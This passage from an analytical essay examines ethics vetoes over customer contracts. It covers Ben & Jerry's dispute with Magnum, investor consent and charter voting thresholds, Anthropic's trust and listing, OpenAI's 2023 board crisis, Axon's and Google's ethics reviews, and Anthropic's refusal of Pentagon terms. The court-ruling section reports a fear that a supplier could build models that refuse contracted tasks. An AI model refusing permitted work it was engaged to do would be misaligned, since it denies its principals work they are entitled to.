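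In December 2025 Unilever finished separating its ice-cream business into a new listed company, Magnum. Fried and Reiter suspect that one aim was to protect Unilever from the independent directors. But ice cream's profit margin was less than half that of Unilever's other product categories, which seems reason enough for the separation. Unilever still held 19.9% of Magnum in March 2026, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, so it could lose money if another dispute lowered Magnum's share price.

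As the separation took effect, Magnum changed the company's bylaws to add a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. Magnum required the remaining independent directors to sign its code of conduct, and they resigned instead. By late January 2026 only the owner's two appointees remained. Magnum argues that the directors had become ineligible rather than been removed.

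Before these changes, Van den Hoek judged the board's control over its own membership "surprisingly resilient" compared with the agreement's social promises. The directors' right to choose their successors had lasted 25 years, but it did not stop the owner from changing who could serve.

The directors challenged the changes in court, but on 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments. More of the claims might have survived if the 2000 agreement had given them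 a right to sue in their own names.

Five days later Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors, found with the help of a search firm, who all had experience in civil rights or social justice. Cohen called the appointments improper. A spokeswoman told the Dutch news agency ANP that Magnum had nothing to do with them, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*. But Magnum can appoint the chief executive, and the 2000 agreement intended independent directors to choose their own successors, when none were left to do so. The new directors may act independently, but knowing how their predecessors lost their seats could discourage them from opposing Magnum.

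In counterclaims filed in September, Magnum also accuses Mittal of abusive conduct, appointing friends to the board and channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she founded. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) includes her lawyer's reply that the accusations are part of a campaign of intimidation over her support for Palestinian rights. Mittal is suing for defamation. The accusations are unproven, but a board that chooses its own members needs some outside check on favouritism. Magnum could have sought one without forcing out all the independent directors.

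Ben & Jerry's still takes political positions. In September, Cohen charged that the brand had shied away from criticising the Trump administration, and its spokesman answered by listing recent stands on immigration enforcement, voting rights and refugees (Food Processing, *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026). These campaigns show that Magnum tolerates some activism, but not whether the new directors could refuse a contract it wanted. *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* (Neerman, 2026) reports that the founders were still trying to separate the brand from Magnum in late October. The court has yet to decide whether Magnum's eligibility rules are valid. If they are, directors at Ben & Jerry's can choose their successors only from people those rules allow.

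## Investor consent: how owners accept, limit or remove the veto

Unilever had to accept or reject Ben & Jerry's independent board when it bought the company, but investors in an AI company usually get several chances to bargain over an ethics veto. They can refuse to fund a company that has one, insist on a way to remove it, or wait until the company needs money and then ask it to drop the veto.

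### When investors must agree

The founders of the hypothetical company can write a veto over police contracts into its charter when they set it up, because nobody else owns shares yet. Adding one is harder once investors hold preferred shares, which pay out before the founders' ordinary shares if the company is sold. These shares usually come with investor consent rights, which bar the company from taking listed actions unless certain investors agree. The list nearly always includes charter changes that hurt the preferred shareholders, and an investor can plausibly argue that a power to turn away paying customers would hurt them.

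The veto is open to renegotiation in every funding round, because a new investor normally asks for a rewritten charter. Suppose the company has cash for four months and a fund offers $30 million if the veto is removed. The fund has no right to remove it, but the founders will probably propose doing so themselves. Fried and Reiter cite Weiss's warning that venture investors, who pay in instalments, can use later instalments to make a company give safety less priority. An investor who knew about the veto when buying shares has less reason to complain about it, since the share price presumably reflected it.

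A buyer who acquires all of a company's shares can rewrite its charter the next day. When a company lists on a stock market, its preferred shares normally convert into ordinary shares and most of its private agreements with investors end. The company adopts a new charter before listing, so its existing owners decide whether to keep the veto. Public investors then accept that decision by buying shares. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its structure could produce decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. After such a warning, shareholders can hardly claim that a refused contract surprised them.

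### Terms that collide with a veto

Investors' consent rights and an ethics director's veto are both powers to block decisions, so they seldom conflict over a single contract. An investor who can block new debt or a merger can't use that right to make the company accept a police contract the director has refused. Conflict arises when refusals together amount to a change that requires investor consent, such as a change in the company's main business. If police forces bring in 60% of revenue and the director refuses all their contracts, investors can argue that she has changed the business without their consent. The charter should say that a refusal never counts as such a change.

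Investors who lead a funding round usually get a board seat, and the shareholders sign an agreement to vote for one another's nominees. If the ethics director's seat depends only on that agreement, the parties can take it away by amending the agreement, even though the charter still provides for a veto. The charter should require the same majority to remove her as to delete the veto, so that investors who lack the votes to delete it can't replace her instead.

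Forced-sale clauses, which lawyers call drag-along rights, are more dangerous. If certain owners, typically the founders and most of the preferred shareholders, approve a sale of the company, everyone else must sell on the same terms. A charity that holds a special share carrying a veto could have to sell it too. The company could exempt that share, but few investors would agree, because the charity could then block the sale through which they hope to get their money back. They might accept a clause that permits a sale to any buyer who agrees in writing to be bound by the veto.

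### What Google promised DeepMind

The best-known promise of this kind dates from January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory. DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale, and Google agreed. Google never published a list of members or a decision by the board. In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that a confidential agreement would give the board control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) if DeepMind ever built it. As described, the board had no role in ordinary customer contracts.

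The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks. Their request is some evidence that the 2014 promise had not given them lasting control.

DeepMind's founders had the most leverage over Google just before they signed the sale. Afterwards they worked for Google, and because the terms of its promise to create an ethics board were secret, neither staff nor the public could hold it to them. Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their disputes, but they at least had a published agreement to take to court. A seller who wants stronger protection could give a charity the right to sue the buyer, and could arrange for part of the price to be held back and paid to that charity if the buyer abolishes the veto within, say, five years.

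### How many votes it takes to delete the veto

Suppose the founders of the invented company now have 40% of the votes, investors 35% and staff 25%. Everyone votes, and each group votes as a block. No group can delete the veto alone, so deleting it depends on which groups have enough votes together.

| Votes needed | Founders and investors (75%) | Founders and staff (65%) | Investors and staff (60%) |
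|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | Can delete it | Can delete it | Can delete it |
| Two-thirds | Can delete it | Cannot | Cannot |
| 85% | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |

If a simple majority of votes can delete the veto, any two of the three groups (founders, investors and staff) are enough, and they will probably delete it the first time it costs serious money. At two-thirds, only the founders and investors can delete it together, and the staff have no say. At 85%, all three groups must agree, and any single shareholder with more than 15% of the votes can block the deletion.

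A funding round changes these sums even if nobody amends the charter. If a new investor takes 20% of the votes, the founders fall to 32%, the old investors to 28% and the staff to 20%. The old and new investors then hold 48% between them, or 68% with the staff. That is more than the two-thirds needed to delete the veto, so the founders can no longer block its removal as they could before the round.

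Delaware law gives a veto written into the charter some protection. The board must propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, so shareholders who want to remove the veto may have to replace the directors first. If the charter requires a supermajority vote, section 242 of the Delaware Code requires the same supermajority to remove that requirement. If a charity holds the veto through a special class of shares, the same section generally gives that class its own vote on any amendment that harms its rights. A company that wants other shareholders to be able to end the charity's power therefore needs to write a way to do so into the charter from the start.

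Mergers can bypass these protections. Delaware courts have interpreted charter terms that protect shareholders against amendments as excluding changes made through a merger, unless the wording includes them. The founders and investors could merge the company into an empty shell whose charter has no veto, and the 85% rule might never apply. The rule should expressly cover mergers.

A high threshold for changing the veto clause protects bad drafting as well as good. A veto over "any sale to a police force" would cover a payroll program for a rural police station but miss a private contractor that buys the analysis software and runs it for the police. Both mistakes are easy to see and fix, but if a change needs 85% of the votes, an investor with 16% can block the fix until the company gives him something he wants. If the clause names the ethics director personally and she dies, the company may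 be unable to sign any police contract until all three groups agree on new wording.

The company can reduce this risk by entrenching fewer of the veto's terms. It could require an 85% shareholder vote to abolish the veto or remove its holder, but keep the list of covered contracts in a separate schedule that the board may change with the holder's consent. It could also have the veto lapse on a set date unless shareholders renew it, which would limit the damage from poor drafting but allow opponents to wait for the veto to expire.

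### The Moelis dispute

Much of this bargaining happens in private agreements instead of the charter, and for two years it was unclear how far Delaware law allowed that. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed an agreement requiring advance approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of action, including hiring and dismissing senior officers. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023.

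In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that these approval rights were invalid. Under Section 141, the board manages the company unless the charter says otherwise, and the agreement left the board little it could decide freely. The judge, Travis Laster, observed that Moelis could have had most of the same powers by putting them in the charter.

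Company lawyers protested that many businesses had similar agreements, and the legislature responded within months by passing section 122(18), which lets a company promise a shareholder, without a shareholder vote, not to act without a named person's approval. The section took effect on 1 August 2024. Opponents, including many law professors, objected that a board could now hand its powers to a favoured investor without asking the other owners. Supporters replied that the law only restored what everyone had assumed was valid.

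The new section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the courts decided those under the old rules. In *Seavitt v. N-Able* (2024), Laster held that a company couldn't make such an agreement valid by stating in its charter that the charter was subject to the agreement. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the pension fund had waited too long to sue. It did not decide whether Laster had been right about section 141. That question matters much less for new agreements, because section 122(18) now governs them.

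Under the section, the invented company can promise a charity an ethics veto, or promise an investor that it will never create one. Unlike a charter clause, the charity's agreement can't be amended by shareholders who didn't sign it. But the agreement isn't enforceable against the company where it contradicts the charter, so shareholders with enough votes could try to defeat it by amending the charter to let the chief executive sign any lawful sale. The charity would be safest with the veto in both documents.

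### Anthropic's votes after its listing

When Anthropic created its trust, it let a large enough majority of shareholders end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch", and Anthropic called it a "failsafe". Anthropic's "guardians", Fried and Reiter's word for people who can put a mission above investors' wishes, therefore hold office only as long as enough shareholders tolerate them. Anthropic planned to raise the required majorities as the trust gained power, on the theory that early mistakes would need correcting and later ones would matter more.

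According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its claims, 75% of the voting power could change the trust's terms until November 2025, not counting the trust's own share and non-voting preferred shares. Majorities of the founders and the preferred shareholders could also change them. The entry is only a lead, but if it is right, investors at that stage needed either a very large majority or the founders' help.

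The listing in November 2026 moved votes away from investors. The founders' special Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a majority of its seven holders decides how to cast them. As Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, any four of them can therefore outvote all the public shareholders combined. The public's Class A shares carry the other 49.9%, and the founders own some of those too. The holdings Financial Express lists for the seven add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including certain stock options.

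Amazon and Google, two of the company's largest backers, hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. According to NDTV Profit, these generally convert to Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. If the two companies sold their shares, unaffiliated buyers would gain votes, but the founders would keep their 50.1%.

The trust can still be overruled after the listing, but apparently by different people. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule it together. Employees vote on special matters through Class E shares, which carry no right to profits and which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. They have less to gain from a higher share price than a pension fund would, but they work for the founders, and their special votes expire when the founders' share does.

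It is less clear whether outside investors can still end the trust without the founders. If votes on the trust are counted like votes on general matters, the investors can't, because they hold at most 49.9% of the votes and so can't reach a supermajority. If the count leaves out the founders' special share, they might be able to. Stokel-Walker writes only that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties. The Standard reports that the filing provides for the trust's share to disappear or pass to someone else, to "preserve long-term flexibility". If that happened, someone else would choose the directors, but they would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose. These accounts don't confirm that the investor kill switch Fried and Reiter described in May 2026 still exists in that form.

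The founders may also have a say over the trust's own majority on the board. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an AI-assisted summary of a CTV News report, says that the trust elects three directors alone and nominates a fourth. Appointing or removing that fourth director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Thezvi likewise calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. If this is right, trustees who wanted the board to stop a contract could count on three of seven votes and would need a fourth from a director acceptable to the founders.

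### OpenAI in November 2023

Investors can reverse a decision they dislike without any of these rights. In 2023 investors could buy a stake in the subsidiary that owned OpenAI's business, but the nonprofit parent's board controlled the subsidiary. The investors had no vote on that board, and its directors had no duty to make money for them.

On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to take them. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that the staff held valuable shares in a company then worth more than $80 billion, and that venture investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was chief executive again within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

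The directors had all the legal power they needed, but nearly all the company's value lay in employees who could leave and who would lose a great deal of money if the dismissal stood. Once a competitor had promised to hire them, the board risked controlling a company without staff, which a charter clause can do little to prevent.

An ethics director who refuses the police contract is in less danger, because few engineers would resign over $4 million a year. She would face much more pressure if she refused a contract on which the next funding round or the value of everyone's shares depended. Staff might also take her side and threaten management with resignations instead.

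The episode alarmed investors elsewhere. TIME reports that Anthropic's investors and customers spent that weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't. Investors who have watched one board nearly destroy a company are likely to ask the next company's board for a removal right, whatever they think of its mission.

OpenAI's investors still have no such right over the foundation, which kept control in the 2025 reorganisation because two attorneys general insisted on it. The investors may get another chance to bargain when OpenAI tries to list its shares. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that the company may ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure lowers the price investors will pay.

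### Fried and Reiter on removing guardians

Fried and Reiter start with accountability to explain why investors might want a right to remove guardians. Shareholders can replace an ordinary director, but only other guardians can replace a self-appointed guardian. Her legal duties don't make up for this because they let her put the mission first. This argument seems broadly correct but slightly too strong for OpenAI, where the attorneys general can enforce the foundation's commitments in court.

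Fried and Reiter then argue that no pay scheme can make up for the missing accountability. A company can pay managers more when profits rise, but nobody can measure a benefit to humanity well enough to pay guardians for it. Critics usually conclude that guardians will give in to founders, investors and staff with shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this may happen but add that guardians may also do too much, since they bear little of the loss when they are wrong. If a guardian harms investors but advances the mission, the arrangement has worked as intended. Fried and Reiter are concerned about "double trouble", in which a guardian harms both investors and the mission.

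Their evidence is that this happened at the only two companies where investors had no right to remove the guardians. At Ben & Jerry's, the refusal of a licence ended with the licensee holding permanent rights. At OpenAI, the dismissal nearly wiped out the investors, and the researchers best known for caring about safety eventually left to start competitors.

The OpenAI half of this is weaker. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. If so, the directors were mainly dealing with a chief executive they no longer believed, which any board may have to do. Fried and Reiter also name Mira Murati among the safety-minded researchers who left, but as chief technology officer she had helped bring ChatGPT to market. They claim only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe.

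Both cases could also support nearly the opposite conclusion, that the guardians had too little power, because they were easy to defeat despite their formal protections. Permanent sales in Israel resulted from Unilever going around the Ben & Jerry's directors, not from the directors' refusal of the licence. At OpenAI, staff and investors reversed the dismissal within days. With only two cases, it is hard to tell whether better protected guardians would have served their missions or done even more damage.

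Fried and Reiter argue that letting investors remove guardians by a large majority, as Anthropic does, can reduce the risk of double trouble. A guardian who knows that investors can remove her will probably avoid reckless decisions, and if she makes one anyway, investors can limit their losses. They concede that the same right makes her more likely to do too little. They don't conclude that every company should adopt it, and they say they don't know whether OpenAI's irremovable guardians are good for society. They also predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. If they are right, most founders will have to choose between an ethics veto held by people investors can remove and no ethics veto at all.

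Investors have most reason to use their right to remove the director when her veto matters most. The invented company is valued at ten times annual revenue, so the police contract would add about $40 million to its value. If investors own 35% of the shares, the director's refusal costs them $14 million. Removing her might cost them $20 million in bad publicity, lost staff and legal fees, so they leave her in place. Then a defence ministry offers a contract worth $100 million a year, which would add $1 billion to the company's value. Refusing it would cost the investors $350 million and the founders, who own 40%, $400 million. Together the two groups hold 75% of the shares, enough to remove her if the threshold is two-thirds.

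An ethics director who knows that investors could remove her veto if she blocks a large contract may approve it to keep her power over smaller ones. The veto would appear to work because she had refused many customers, but none of them would have offered much money. A removal right protects investors against a reckless director, but they can't judge from the size of their loss whether she is reckless or right.

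Research on mission drift, the gradual shift from a stated purpose towards profit, gives a reason to worry about this more than about overzealous guardians. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review note, calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders" who care more about profit than about the social mission, and suggests that the drift may be inevitable. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, also cited by Fried and Reiter, describe the influence of public-interest directors at companies such as OpenAI as largely symbolic because they lack shareholders' backing. Roberto Tallarita similarly predicted in the Harvard Business Review in 2023 that even creative structures would struggle against a company's need for huge investments. If these writers are right, a removal right gives more power to those who favour profit, who were already likely to prevail.

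Fried and Reiter also doubt that one company's restraint achieves much. If the invented company refuses to sell to the police, a competitor without an ethics director can sell them something similar. This objection is serious where the products are interchangeable, but weaker if the competitor's software is worse or takes another year to arrive, because the journalists in that country would at least gain some time.

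A company could let investors remove an ethics director but make it harder to use that right against a single refusal. Removal could take effect only six months after the vote, and the terms could bar the company from signing the refused contract for two years after that. Investors could then remove a director who repeatedly blocked harmless sales, but they would gain little by removing her over one tender that closes within months. They would probably ask for a lower share price in return.

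## What happened at AI companies when contracts were disputed

No AI company is known to have held a vote in which an ethics director could block a customer contract. The public disputes involve reviewers with less power, mostly advisory panels and committees of managers. In the largest dispute, Anthropic's chief executive himself refused the Pentagon's terms.

### Axon's ethics panel

Axon makes Tasers, police body cameras and the software that stores their footage. In 2018 it created an AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board, whose members included law professors, police leaders and computer scientists. They could only advise the company and had no vote on its board of directors.

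In its first report, in June 2019, the panel advised Axon against putting face recognition on body cameras. An officer's camera could compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, so a false match might lead the officer to stop or even shoot the wrong person. The panel wanted much higher accuracy, equal accuracy across races and sexes, and an open democratic decision in any place that adopted the technology. Axon agreed not to sell face matching on its body cameras for the time being, though its researchers would keep studying it.

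The panel probably deserves only part of the credit. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had already told investors in 2018 that face recognition wasn't accurate enough for police to act on, and the company had no finished product to withdraw. San Francisco had also banned its own agencies from using the technology a month before Axon's commitment. But the panel turned Smith's provisional doubt into a public commitment with stated reasons, which made it more embarrassing to drop.

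The next dispute was over drones armed with Tasers. Smith badly wanted them because he believed they could save lives by giving police an alternative to guns. For about a year the panel considered a small trial in which police would fly such a drone only where they might otherwise shoot someone. In May 2022 it voted eight to four against the trial.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for schools, which would work with live feeds from cameras inside the buildings. The panel, which had never reviewed the plan, learned of it shortly before the announcement and urged Smith to hold back.

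The panel had voted on a police trial, so Smith could say that he hadn't overruled it. But the plan for schools went much further than the trial the panel had just rejected, and it added constant surveillance of children. A referral rule that covered only named projects would not have covered the school plan either.

Critics attacked the announcement immediately, and within four days Smith had paused the project and nine panel members had resigned. Only eight had voted against the police trial, so at least one of the nine had not opposed it but still would not accept the plan for schools or the way Smith had handled it. Smith knew about the resignations when he paused the project, because his statement announcing the pause expressed regret over them. He had gone ahead despite the vote, and apparently stopped because of the resignations and public criticism, although nobody outside Axon can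 tell how much each contributed.

Axon later formed a new advisory group, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, and expanded its drone business, buying the Belgian manufacturer Sky-Hero in 2023.

Axon has also returned to face recognition. The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The 50 or so officers taking part received no alerts on the street, and staff checked the matches afterwards. Smith described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, the New York University law professor who had chaired the old panel, told the agency he was worried that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert scrutiny.

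The trial didn't clearly break Axon's 2019 promise, which applied to sales and allowed for improvements in the technology. But the panel had also asked for a democratic decision before any use, and Friedman's complaint suggests he thought Axon had not met that condition. The panel's advice delayed the product by about six years at most, and some of that delay would have happened anyway while the technology improved.

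### Google's protest, principles and committees

Google's best-known refusal came from its staff. In 2017 the company agreed to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. No ethics panel had published power over the contract. BOOM's *Anthropic–Pentagon Dispute*, an article by Emmanuelle Vaast of McGill University, reports that 4,000 employees protested and Google announced it would not renew the contract.

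Staff protests changed Google's decision on Maven, but the company still worked on the project until the contract ran out in 2019. The Pentagon then used other suppliers, including Palantir. The protesters had power that an ethics director lacks, because Google needed their skills and competed with other companies to hire people like them, so it had reason to fear losing them.

In June 2018 Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The missing certifications alone might have been enough to make it withdraw, so this is weak evidence that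 Google lost a contract because of its principles.

In March 2019 Google tried to add outside reviewers by announcing an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which would meet four times that year and give advice. Its members included Floridi, who now sits on Reality Defender's ethics committee. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. The council never met, so we can't tell whether its advice would have changed a contract, but its closure shows that staff who distrust a panel's members can bring it down as easily as management can.

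Reuters reported in 2021 that a financial firm had asked Google in 2020 for AI to help it decide whom to lend money to. A committee inside Google's cloud business turned the request down because a system that learned from past loans might repeat racial and sex discrimination. The committee then decided to avoid all deals involving creditworthiness until someone had solved that problem.

Google is one of the few documented cases in which reviewers at an AI company refused a proposed deal before it was signed. The reviewers were Google employees, and senior management could have changed their powers at any time. Being insiders may have helped, because they could see the proposal early and understood how the system would learn. The customer was also an ordinary company that could not retaliate as a government can.

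In February 2025, Google removed its weapons and surveillance pledges from its principles. The new version refers instead to human oversight, international law and human rights. Vaast thinks Google dropped the pledges to win defence contracts. Google explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments on national security. Both explanations could be true. Management had written the pledges alone and could delete them without a vote by shareholders, staff or an outside body.

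Google has since become a large military supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million, and that December Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. According to The Information, in April 2026 Google agreed to let the department use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Hundreds of employees had asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse such work, but this time the protest did not stop the deal. Far fewer employees took part than in 2018, and the company no longer had a written pledge they could accuse it of breaking.

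### Anthropic refuses two uses

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, began over new terms for an existing customer. In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms that applied were looser than Anthropic's commercial ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without human involvement.

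The Defense Department seemed content with Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude. While they were in place, one of its agencies gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in all the department's contracts for AI services.

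Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Between December and March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select human targets, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

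On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told him that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept and threatened to label it a supply chain risk if it refused. That designation is meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on the military. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military.

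Anthropic had less than a veto. The judge found that its restrictions on the department were purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic might never have known. Its real power was to refuse a new contract, as any supplier can. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, although the department's evidence in the other court case suggests otherwise.

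### Who decided at Anthropic

Management appears to have made the decision. The judge's account of the negotiations names Amodei and Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, and mentions no vote by the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No public record of such a vote is known. Amodei is also a director, so he may well have discussed the matter with the other directors, who may have supported him without a vote.

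Richard Fontaine, a member of the trust, was well qualified to advise on this dispute. When Anthropic announced that he was joining, it cited his four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. But no published source shows what advice, if any, the trust gave.

The Bloomberg Government commentary *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* emphasises the companies' different structures. It describes Anthropic as existing mainly to pursue a social mission under the trust's supervision, and OpenAI as now mainly a profit-making company whose surplus can go to its nonprofit parent. Structure may have helped Amodei, since directors chosen by a trust are less likely to dismiss a chief executive for turning down money. But structure alone can't explain the different outcomes, because OpenAI signed even though its foundation has more power over its board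 than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic's.

Amodei's own views are the simpler explanation, and a company with the same trust but a different chief executive might have signed. Amodei had written and spoken publicly about both uses before the deadline, and Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

Anthropic's investors were divided over its dispute with the Pentagon. Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* describes a lack of support, while Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, reports that some investors held opposite views. If any investors tried to make Amodei give way, they failed.

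Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. thezvi gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so the contract would have been about 0.15% of its annual revenue at that rate. But the government responded to the refusal by blacklisting Anthropic, which the company says has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A smaller company, or one running out of cash, could hardly have taken that risk.

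### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. It won the first case on 27 August 2026, when a California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing before acting. She noted that the department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after blacklisting it, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The department could still choose a different supplier, but it could not punish Anthropic with a general ban.

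In the second case, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a separate law on supply chains. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. But Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would build a future version to refuse tasks the department considered part of the contract.

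The two rulings differ on the facts less than they seem to. The California judge found that Anthropic couldn't access a model the department was already running. The Washington majority was more concerned about how Anthropic designs its models. These positions are compatible, because a supplier that can't access a deployed model still designs later versions.

If the Washington ruling stands, it could cause difficulties for any company with an ethics veto. A department might cite a supplier's right to switch off a misused function as evidence that the supplier is a security risk, even if the ethics director's reasons are sensible. A company that refuses to sign the contract gives the government less to object to.

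Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not yet decided. For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

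People with no formal say at Anthropic have also supported it in court. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs on Anthropic's side from retired military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and technology trade groups. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in their personal capacities. This support came after Amodei had refused, so it can't have caused his refusal, but it may make it easier for him to maintain it.

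The refusal didn't immediately keep Claude out of military operations. The government wanted Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months while agencies switched to other products. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* notes that US Central Command apparently used Claude in a new offensive after Trump announced the ban.

### OpenAI takes the contract

On the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI agreed to supply the department with AI for classified work. The company said it had obtained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Within days it amended the agreement to add a clause that, according to Privacy International, forbids the department to use OpenAI's systems "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans.

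The amendment is narrower than it first appears. Because it says "intentionally", it may not cover an analyst who collects information on Americans while searching foreign data, and it does not protect people in other countries. Privacy International complains that AI companies treat harm to users outside America as acceptable. Still, the new wording is more specific than a promise to obey the law, which would allow a great deal of surveillance using data the government buys from brokers.

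No reviewer outside management is known to have asked for the amendment. Altman had hastily negotiated the original deal himself, and it drew intense public criticism. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the foundation's safety committee reviewed the agreement.

OpenAI later hired someone to work on these questions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*, reports that the company approached Sarah Yager soon after signing and that she started in June as its first human rights and responsible deployment lead. Yager, who has 30 years' experience in the field, at first suspected that OpenAI wanted her for its image. She took the job after talking to employees, particularly younger ones who were worried about what they were building.

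Yager says she has already influenced the models. She brought in international experts to prompt the models about high-stakes military situations, and engineers adjusted the models in response. One aim was to make the models answer properly on the laws of war, including the Geneva Conventions. She says nobody had done this before.

This work is useful and may affect more users than a decision on one contract would. But it concerns how a model answers, and a military customer can misuse even a model that describes the Geneva Conventions perfectly. Forlini's article doesn't mention Yager having any power to see, delay or refuse a contract, and Yager describes her method as persuasion. As an employee, she also depends on the managers she is trying to persuade. Her account is the only evidence so far of what she has changed, and she gave it on stage at an industry conference while working for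 OpenAI.

### IBM's internal board

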